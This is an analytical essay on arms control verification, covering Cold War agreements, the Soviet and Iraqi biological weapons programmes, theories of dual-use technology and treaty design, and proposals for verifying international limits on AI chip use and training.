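Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. It was originally a pair of teleprinter links and was meant to reduce the danger of accidental war. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft had suddenly taken off in the eastern Mediterranean to help an American ship that had come under attack.

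The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with American and Soviet warships that harassed each other. In 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. Serious incidents became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

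Neither arrangement limited any weapon or required a state to reveal its secrets. A captain can see whether another ship is following the rules, and neither navy wanted a collision to start a war. Measures like these can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but they are of little use against a laboratory that a government is hiding.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), the programme had a plant in Arkansas that could produce 650 tons of agent a month. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but created no inspection system. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

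The Soviet Union decided to expand its programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1972. The aim was to use genetic engineering to make germs more useful in war. In 1973 and 1974 the leadership created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and biotechnology business.

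Davis, who worked on the subject in British defence intelligence, estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Another 15,000 worked at military facilities. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites. At least nine sites could each have produced hundreds of tons of agent in wartime, and planners intended to use smallpox and plague against cities. The programme also worked towards small, mobile production units that inspectors would be unable to find. It was cheap compared with nuclear weapons.

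The Soviet Union may have broken the treaty banning biological weapons because it mistakenly believed the United States was breaking it too. Davis writes that Soviet officials did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up such weapons. According to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas found in their history of the programme that the Soviet Union appears to have increased its production of anthrax because it wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. If so, inspections in the United States might have helped to restrain the Soviet Union.

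Zilinskas adds a domestic motive, which is that Soviet biology had fallen behind and scientists gained support for genetic engineering by promoting its military uses. Inspections in America would not have removed this motive. The available evidence is not enough to determine how much each motive mattered, because the official documents remain secret and most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat employees who had no access to top-level decisions.

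The first public clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that the authorities blamed contaminated meat, had more than 100 stray dogs and other animals killed, and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some Western experts, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, found the story plausible. In the early 1990s, a team led by Meselson established that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

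Western governments were also looking less carefully than before. Davis says that they closed intelligence desks after 1972 and that even after the Sverdlovsk leak a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". They got firm evidence only in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. With the payoffs used earlier and one-year periods, a seven-year delay was already enough to make cheating worthwhile.

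Britain and the United States responded cautiously because they did not want to undermine Gorbachev. They pressed Moscow in private and sent a joint team to Biopreparat sites in January 1991. A second senior official, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992. That year, after ordering the programme to stop, President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Britain and the United States still had enough doubts to challenge Russia openly in 1993. Under Putin, Zilinskas notes, officials again say that the programme was purely defensive, and the military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

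The discovery did not lead to inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite Leitenberg and Zilinskas's finding that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own work on defences against germ weapons. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention. This fits the theory that states refuse monitoring when it threatens their secrets.

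The Biological Weapons Convention fits Coe and Vaynman's model less well. The model predicts no deal when a rival's weapons are hard to see and inspections are too dangerous, yet many governments signed the convention. The simplest explanation is that the United States had already decided it could do without biological weapons because it had a large nuclear arsenal. Its decision did not depend on Soviet restraint, so it gave up little by signing, and it had no biological weapons programme to restart as punishment if the Soviets cheated.

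### Iraq before and after 1991

By its own account, Iraq began working on biological weapons in 1974 or earlier. According to Davis, it set up an industrial-scale factory at Al-Hakam in 1988, using equipment from nominally civilian plants, including some that made vaccines. Iraq later said it had 25 missiles ready with biological warheads by the end of 1990.

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon even though it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material. Some of the secret work took place at a site the inspectors visited, but in other buildings. They did not find it because they went only to the places where Iraq had declared material.

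After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A new inspection body, the UN Special Commission, could go almost anywhere. For four years Iraq denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors then established that it had imported tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted loading them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August. Coe and Vaynman credit the defection alone with exposing the programme, which understates the inspectors' role.

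The American-led group that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion reported that the country had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq still continued to obstruct the inspectors. Davis wrote in 1999 that the Special Commission had no confidence that Iraq had given up biological weapons.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, argue that Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. They wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived, and to question the security service that had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded him. Nearly all the obstruction occurred at sites of this kind. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to co-ordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured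 recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

Washington interpreted the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of such weapons, but Iraq had previously hidden its programmes so well that they did not expect to find much. The lack of evidence therefore hardly reassured them. In the terms of the earlier models, Iraq produced the same warning signal whether or not it was armed.

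Fear for the regime explains Iraq's obstruction well. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without this problem, which is more doubtful. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made the removal of Saddam official policy. Iraq could therefore expect little reward for complying. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 after nearly four years away. They entered palaces and found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded in March 2003.

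Coe and Vaynman also argue that enough inspectors could have proved that Iraq was disarmed, since the group that searched after the invasion did so at modest cost. But that group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Before the invasion, inspectors would have had to question witnesses whom Saddam's government could still threaten.

### Weighing the rival explanations

How long a violation stayed hidden depended heavily on the weapon. The figures below are rough because historians disagree about when some of the programmes began.

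| Violation or secret programme | Time before outsiders had strong evidence | Main source of evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | A few years | Satellites | Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
| Russian INF missile | About 5 years | American intelligence on flight tests | Russia deployed the missile and the treaty ended |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 15 years | Defectors | Russia admitted the programme and said it had stopped |
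| Iraqi biological weapons | About 20 years | Inspectors and a defector | The UN destroyed the main factory in 1996 |

Faster detection did not reliably lead to a better result. The United States detected the INF missile much sooner than it learned about Biopreparat, but it could not get Russia to give up the missile. The Soviet biological programme became public at a time when a new Russian government wanted Western help.

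Coe and Vaynman are most convincing where private papers show that officials worried about what inspectors would see. In 1984, for example, the US Defense Department supported unimpeded inspections of government sites under a future chemical weapons treaty. The State Department, the military chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that Soviet inspectors could then enter unrelated secret facilities just by making a complaint. Public positions are less reliable evidence, because the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

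The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections under the treaty, so it did not reject inspections on principle. Coe and Vaynman point out that these inspections put none of its military secrets at risk. But neither superpower had much military use for Antarctica, so the treaty fits equally well with the view that states mainly give up weapons they don't need.

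Perkovich emphasizes domestic politics more. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, and he argues that party divisions have made almost any compromise with Russia or China too politically damaging for American leaders. Coe and Vaynman reply that these disputes are mostly about whether monitoring is good enough, so both sides could satisfy their hawks if intrusive inspections were safe. That is a reasonable account of some Cold War Senate debates, but it does not explain why the United States left the ABM Treaty, since Russia was complying and the United States objected to the limits themselves.

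Maurer notes that states also often use arms control to gain an advantage, for instance by limiting the weapons in which a rival leads. Several of these agreements ended when one side decided the terms no longer suited it, as Japan did in 1934 and the United States in 2002. Good monitoring could not have resolved either dispute.

There are too few cases to measure how much each of these causes matters. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but the United States takes part in all of them. Scholars also already know whether the talks succeeded when they judge how tempting cheating was and how dangerous inspections seemed. If Fearon is right that states bargain seriously only when monitoring looks feasible, many failures left no negotiation to study. A state that cheated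 without getting caught would also appear in the record as having complied.

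## Comparisons across many technologies and treaties

The same few governments take part in most arms control negotiations, and weapons, monitoring and politics often change together. Comparing many technologies or treaties may help separate these influences, but it reduces complicated histories to a few categories.

### Two features of dual-use technology

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have limited many such weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that whether states can limit a technology depends on how its military and civilian uses are related. They examine two features of that relationship, distinguishability and integration.

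Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It is high if the military and civilian versions look different, come from different production processes and appear in different places, and if converting one into the other takes a long time. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, whereas many military drones look like civilian ones. If the uses look alike, a rival needs better intelligence or closer inspections to detect cheating.

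Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high for cheap technologies with many uses, and it affects how much inspectors can learn about things they did not come to check. An inspector who examines one type of drone may discover weaknesses in others that share its parts, or see unrelated weapons stored nearby. Visits to civilian factories can reveal trade secrets and how much the country could produce in wartime.

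Agreements should be easiest when a technology has few uses and its military and civilian forms are easy to tell apart. They should be hardest in the opposite case, which Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, because a rival then needs intrusive inspections and the inspected state has the most to lose from them. Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors can examine a reactor closely without learning much about the rest of the armed forces. Ships have many uses, but a rival can usually recognise a warship without sending inspectors.

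### Results for 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or as a platform for weapons. They found 24 and used a codebook to grade each as high or low on both features. Five technologies changed enough over time to count twice, giving 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
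|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Easy to distinguish | High | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology, hypersonic vehicles |
| Hard to distinguish | High | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

They judge that 23 of the episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

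States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes with high distinguishability, where military uses were easy to recognise, but in only four of the other 11. Victors imposed three of the agreements in the first group on defeated powers. Part of the gap may come from the counting method, since a single modest limit is enough for an episode to count as an agreement, and some episodes allowed much more time to reach one. States had 135 years to agree on a limit for machine guns but only 39 for hypersonic vehicles.

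The evidence that integration prevents agreements is weaker. Among the technologies that are hard to distinguish, states reached agreements on three of the six with low integration and one of the five with high integration. But chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have the same grades, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons in the low-integration group because of their narrow military role, but put biological weapons in the high-integration group, the dead zone. If chemical weapons were moved to the dead zone, the counts would be two of five and two of six, which are almost the same rate. Vaynman and Volpe also count motor vehicles as strong support for the theory, although they list no attempt to limit these vehicles.

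Integration does seem to influence how states verify their agreements. Eight of the limits on widely used but recognisable weapons relied entirely on each side's own intelligence. Others allowed inspectors into only certain ports of entry, as in the Korean armistice, or certain zones, as in the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel.

### Technologies that became easier or harder to recognise

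Technologies that changed over time provide a better test, because the rivals stayed the same. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted inspections of both missile and space sites when it proposed the 1964 missile freeze. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos and launching larger, liquid-fuelled space rockets from well-known centres. By the time of the SALT agreements, the United States had stopped asking for inspections.

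Vaynman and Volpe therefore give more weight to the rockets themselves than to the spy satellites that Coe and Vaynman credited. Their account fits the timing better, since the satellites were already in use in 1964, but the growth of the Soviet arsenal is still a competing explanation.

Space technology changed in the opposite direction. In 1966 American analysts thought it would be extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons there without inspections. But in the 1970s both countries developed spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair or disable it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that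 a full ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could expose sensitive information.

That report may not show what the administration really wanted. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warned in the 1980s that governments might use verification as an excuse to block limits they disliked, and gave the administration's position on anti-satellite weapons as an example. Vaynman and Volpe also cite internal documents from the Carter administration, which expected verification to be extremely difficult even though it was seeking a ban. Those documents are better evidence because the officials had less reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

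### Cyber weapons, space and artificial intelligence

Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons and modern space technology in the dead zone, and they expect military artificial intelligence (AI) to end up there too. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, so a rival would need access to its inner workings to tell them apart. As armies and companies use AI for more tasks, that access would reveal more of their other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control the technology will face insurmountable problems, even after governments better understand what it can do.

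They suggest that states should limit behaviour instead of capabilities, because the effects of an action are easier to see than the development of a weapon. They acknowledge that a victim can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for interference with a satellite, but not for a technology in which one hidden advance could give a state a decisive advantage.

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for artificial intelligence may be too strong. Their results include cases where negotiators reached agreements on technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, by choosing a narrower target. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for instance, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is much easier to detect than their production. Vaynman and Volpe also exclude components such as microprocessors from their comparison. They note that no international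 agreement has limited most of the technologies they exclude, but add that states had little to gain from limiting them. Their results are therefore a poor guide to whether states could limit the components of a dangerous technology if they had strong reasons to.

### How states write treaties

Koremenos (2016), in *Monitoring provisions*, studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. Sixty per cent of all the agreements provide for monitoring, compared with 89 per cent of the disarmament agreements and none of the monetary ones. She finds that states are especially likely to include monitoring when they are unsure how the others will behave, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

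These figures cover only signed agreements. If rivals who cannot agree on inspectors never sign a treaty, most signed disarmament treaties will provide for monitoring, even if disputes over inspection have often ended negotiations. The figures also count treaties as providing for monitoring when governments only report on themselves.

In *(Re)discovering the continent*, Koremenos reports that almost half of economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishments, compared with a much smaller share of security agreements. Without an agreed penalty, states usually respond to cheating by violating the treaty in return or leaving it. Either response may end restraint altogether, much as the permanent trigger strategy does. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) points to milder alternatives. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let the other parties restore sanctions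 without leaving the agreement, and lift them again if Iran returned to compliance.

Kreps (2018), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, observes that fear of cheating draws states towards more legally binding agreements, but that these agreements also make states more wary of being tied down.

### Would states have held back anyway?

A treaty can have an excellent record without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose 10 out of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and a treaty has no effect on any of them. Two of the 10 join, along with 85 of the other 90. Only 2 of the 87 members pursue the bomb, compared with 8 of the 13 countries outside. The treaty looks effective because most of the countries that wanted the bomb stayed out.

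Statisticians call this a selection effect, and there is evidence of it in nuclear agreements. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied all 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States were less likely to ratify if they had reasons to seek the bomb, such as military conflicts, or the resources to build it. The problem affects other treaties too. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that selection bias makes it hard to estimate what treaties achieve.

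Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), is probably the most careful attempt to remove selection bias, which arises because countries choose whether to join a treaty. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the NPT to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In a given year, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

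A sixfold difference is large, but matching can adjust only for what researchers can measure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that a government that wants the bomb has every reason to hide that intention. An unmeasured influence would have to be quite strong to reverse the result, but a weaker one could have exaggerated it. The outcome data may also be biased, because members have more reason than non-members to keep a programme secret, and undiscovered programmes do not appear in the data.

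A treaty can still have an effect even if the states that join are mostly those that don't want the weapon. CSIS also notes that a government may join the NPT reluctantly under pressure from its allies, or inherit membership from predecessors who had no interest in the bomb. If it later wanted the bomb, leaving would be awkward because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty.

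A treaty may also become more effective with time. Kaplow (2022), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, argues that members comply only as long as others do, and that a good record reassures them. This stag hunt logic implies that a conspicuous violation could lead many other members to stop complying, but Egel and Vaynman note that neither North Korea's withdrawal nor Syria's use of chemical weapons had that effect.

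### How domestic change can open the way

The features of a technology usually change slowly, so they can't easily explain why rivals reach an agreement in one year and not a few years earlier. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, explains the timing through domestic politics. A new leader or serious unrest makes a country's future policy harder to predict, and Vaynman argues that this uncertainty can make agreements possible, contrary to what most people would expect.

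If the rivals have been relying on informal understandings, the new uncertainty gives them a reason to protect those understandings, so they put them in writing but add little monitoring. If each has been expecting the other to cheat, uncertainty is an improvement because the rival might now be sincere. They may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

The stag hunt from the beginning can illustrate both. The payoffs are C = 5, T = 3, R = 1 and S = 0, and a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability x. Suppose that, with probability q, monitoring detects a rival's advance early enough for the state to respond and get 1 instead of 0. Monitoring is then worth q(1 − x) to a state that holds back.

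- If x falls from 90 to 50 per cent, light monitoring with q = 0.2 rises in value from 0.02 to 0.1. If an agreement costs 0.05 to negotiate, it becomes worth having only after the change.
- If x rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the state still prefers to advance without monitoring. But the q it needs in order to hold back falls from about 0.78 to 0.14, so inspections that were once inadequate may now be enough.

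Vaynman tests the argument with data on agreements between adversaries and with case studies, including the INF Treaty, the peace between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the Iran agreement. The INF Treaty fits the second path well, since the United States had long expected the Soviet Union to cheat and Gorbachev's rise gave it some reason to reconsider. But Gorbachev also had new aims, so it is hard to tell whether the agreement came from American uncertainty about Soviet policy or from the change in the policy itself.

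Vaynman and Volpe expect verification to depend on the technology, whereas in Vaynman's book it depends on what the rivals previously believed about each other. Comparing agreements on the same weapon between different pairs of rivals could show which matters more.

### The argument from opposed aims

All this work assumes that rivals have something to gain from mutual restraint. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, denies that the United States has any such common interest with Russia and China today. He argues that Washington wants to preserve the international order, while Moscow and Beijing want to replace it and are building up their militaries to that end. He concludes that greater transparency would not persuade them to accept meaningful limits. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need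 it least. For example, the United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France but does not need one.

Gray's remark restates the selection effect, and it identifies a real weakness in the record of successful treaties. It is also difficult to refute, because whenever rivals sign an agreement and keep it, a sceptic can reply that they did not need it.

Trachtenberg's historical evidence is mixed. He points out that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its offensive forces after the 1972 treaty on missile defences, although American officials had hoped the treaty would discourage this. The expansion supports his view that the two sides wanted different things, but much of it was legal under the agreements. He also cites repeated Soviet cheating. Egel and Vaynman reply that the superpowers negotiated the later INF Treaty while earlier violations were still unresolved. They describe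 relations at the time as tense, but by 1987 Gorbachev was trying to improve them, so the case is not a strong answer to Trachtenberg.

Opposed aims and poor monitoring are not entirely separate explanations either. With T = 5, R = 1 and δ = 0.9, a detection probability q of only about 0.11 is enough to deter a state that gets C = 3 from mutual restraint. If the state values restraint at only C = 1.5, q must be at least 0.78. Below C = 1.4, even certain detection is not enough. A rival with partly opposed aims therefore needs closer monitoring, and Trachtenberg is right about any rival whose C is low enough.

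Comparing how the same rivals handle different weapons at the same time could help to show whether incompatible aims or difficulty of monitoring is the bigger obstacle to agreement. Incompatible aims should prevent agreement on any important weapon, while monitoring problems should still allow agreement on weapons that are easy to observe. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on missiles and bombers while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Vaynman and Volpe stress that those talks stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. The contrast favours the monitoring explanation, though the Senate never approved SALT II, and one or both sides may have valued anti-satellite weapons more.

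It would also be revealing if a government rejected limits that its rival could verify without learning any secrets. Washington and Moscow had a workable inspection system for New START but let the treaty expire after disagreeing about what a successor should cover, which fits Trachtenberg's view better. Private papers can help if they show whether officials who complained about verification would have accepted the same limits with perfect monitoring.

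China may provide a clearer test. Vaynman and Volpe think Beijing may be unwilling to discuss limits until its forces match those of the United States. They expect the dual-use problem to be a minor obstacle to limits if China reaches parity by building long-range missiles, but a serious one for cyber and space weapons. Trachtenberg's argument implies that China would reject meaningful limits on all three kinds of weapon.

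## Artificial intelligence: what rivals could observe and what they have agreed

Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their comparison, but most proposals for verifying limits on artificial intelligence (AI) begin with them. Developers train an advanced AI model by adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights) as it processes enormous amounts of data. Training the strongest models takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A rival state may be able to observe these machines even if it can't see the software they run.

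### What shows from outside

Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so outsiders can estimate their output fairly well. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their substations and cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to spot. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore expect tracking chips from the factory onwards to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

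A rival can't tell the purpose of a computation from the chips and buildings used for it. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would distinguish the two if a government was trying to mislead its rival. Better algorithms, which reduce the number of chips a given model needs, are even harder to observe because they may amount to a few pages of code. A finished but unreleased model may leave no outward sign.

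In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). He may have been boasting, and a range of one to two years leaves a wide margin of error for anyone estimating the response window.

### Counting and locating chips

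Under the simplest proposal, each state would declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this at once because it needs no new technology. But states would have to let foreign inspectors into the buildings, where they would learn the size and layout of each site and might see unrelated military work. The United States and China have no such arrangement.

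Even a very accurate count of chips can miss a worrying number of them. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent, 10,000 are unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart think it may be necessary to monitor even sites with about 5,000 chips, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

The first inventory would probably be the hardest. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. An inventory of legally acquired chips inside China would then miss about two fifths of that computing power. The countries that host the rented chips could count them,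 but a count would not show who was using them.

American export controls make this task easier in one respect, because they concentrate advanced chips in fewer countries, but they also encourage China to make its own. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, as it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington can count chips from Chinese factories only with Beijing's help or through espionage.

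Chips could also report their own location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. Using servers in several places narrows the area further. This exposes less than an inspection because it need only reveal a chip's rough location. However, it works only if the chip can resist tampering by a government, and Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that chip security would probably have to improve first. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had developed optional location software for its customers, a much less demanding use than checking on a rival state.

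### Checking what the chips are doing

Verifying that nobody is using the chips for a forbidden training run is harder than locating them. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run would take 10 million. The operator must account for at least 88.6 per cent of the hours to rule out such a run. If the country has ten such data centres, the unexplained hours at all of them count towards the same total, so the required share rises to 98.9 per cent.

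| Chip-hours a forbidden run would take | Share to account for with one data centre | Share with ten data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 88.6% | 98.9% |
| 5 million | 94.3% | 99.4% |
| 2.5 million | 97.1% | 99.7% |

As the lower rows show, each time better algorithms halve the computing a dangerous model needs, the number of hours that can go unexplained also halves.

To check the records, a verifier could repeat a sample of the declared work and see whether the results match. If a forbidden run consisted of 500 falsely described jobs, a random 1 per cent sample of all jobs would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But the verifier would have to handle the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and concede that building one would be very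 difficult.

Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers to users but would be too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising ideas, because it probably needs only minor changes to existing technology.

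The most ambitious proposals would use hardware to verify how AI chips are used. A secure processor attached to each chip could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared task and report only whether they match. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They judged that the great majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, although more physical access could often make up for missing technology.

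A device that reported only "match" or "no match" would largely avoid the trade-off between transparency and security. But the inspected state would have to trust that the device was not passing secrets to its rival, and governments already worry about this with chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden means of tracking them or shutting them down.

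States might also want to test each other's models. Chips with a protected area can run a test approved by both sides and keep each side's secrets hidden from the other. Basic versions of this technology exist, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a determined government. They also consider the science of such tests immature, and even a secure test would show little if nobody knew how to measure the dangerous ability.

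### Insiders and intelligence

People who work on a secret project may know its purpose, which counting chips cannot establish. Interviews and whistleblower programmes have a long history in arms control, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. If each member of a project independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of exposure within a year would be 63 per cent for a team of 100 and 18 per cent for a team of 20.

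Those figures may be far too optimistic for a state that watches its scientists closely, since Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and still kept its secret for about 15 years. Interviews can also expose more than inspections do, because an engineer who can explain what a model is for can usually also explain how it works.

National intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects without needing anyone's permission. They may find sites that a rival has not declared, which inspectors of declared sites cannot do. But their evidence is private, and an agreement that relied on it alone would face the same problems that the INF Treaty faced over Russia's 9M729 missile.

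### The case for a verified pause

*Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes a verified pause in AI development. The best argument for it is that a race between the US and China may produce systems that neither government can control, and that governments can regulate the chips before this happens. Training a leading AI model requires a large stock of scarce equipment, while biological weapons never required anything as easy to regulate.

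One objection to a pause on training is that people could still improve algorithms, so a limit that is safe on the first day may be too generous two years later. In Gan's model, growing stocks of chips would also shorten the response window during a pause. A treaty could address both problems by tightening the limit every year and restricting new chips, but each addition would give the parties more to negotiate.

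Some people in the industry want to slow AI development without stopping it completely. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. A later agreement could rely on these tools if they worked, but the letter does not commit any state to using them.

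Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for a law that would put evaluators inside leading American laboratories, let the government block risky training, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before laboratories use a much stronger model to build the next one. These rules would not bind China, but they might make an agreement easier to reach, because a government with evaluators in its own laboratories could make more credible declarations about those laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing suggests that evaluators could also shorten the time a lead stays hidden. But if only one side waits, its rival gains up to three months with each generation of models.

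### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. A state that saw its rival approaching a decisive lead in AI would sabotage the project, at first through covert cyberattacks and as a last resort by attacking its data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter both sides from seeking such a lead. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

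Sabotage is attractive because it can stop a secret advance, not just punish it afterwards. In the trigger-strategy example with a decisive advance and δ = 0.9, restraint holds only if the advance has at most a 44 per cent chance of success. Suppose a state notices 80 per cent of such projects in time and its sabotage stops 70 per cent of those it notices. The chance of success is then 44 per cent, which is just low enough. If the state notices only 70 per cent of projects, the chance rises to 51 per cent and deterrence fails.

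The threat of sabotage therefore still depends on the hardest kind of monitoring. Satellites can find a data centre, but the saboteur has to know how close the model inside is to giving its owner a decisive lead. A state that misjudges this might attack too late to achieve anything, or might start a war by attacking a harmless project. If the probability of a false alarm were 5 per cent a year, a state that acted on every alarm would have a 40 per cent chance of attacking by mistake at least once in ten years. Covert sabotage may also fail to deter because the victim mistakes it for an accident, as Iranian engineers at first did with Stuxnet.

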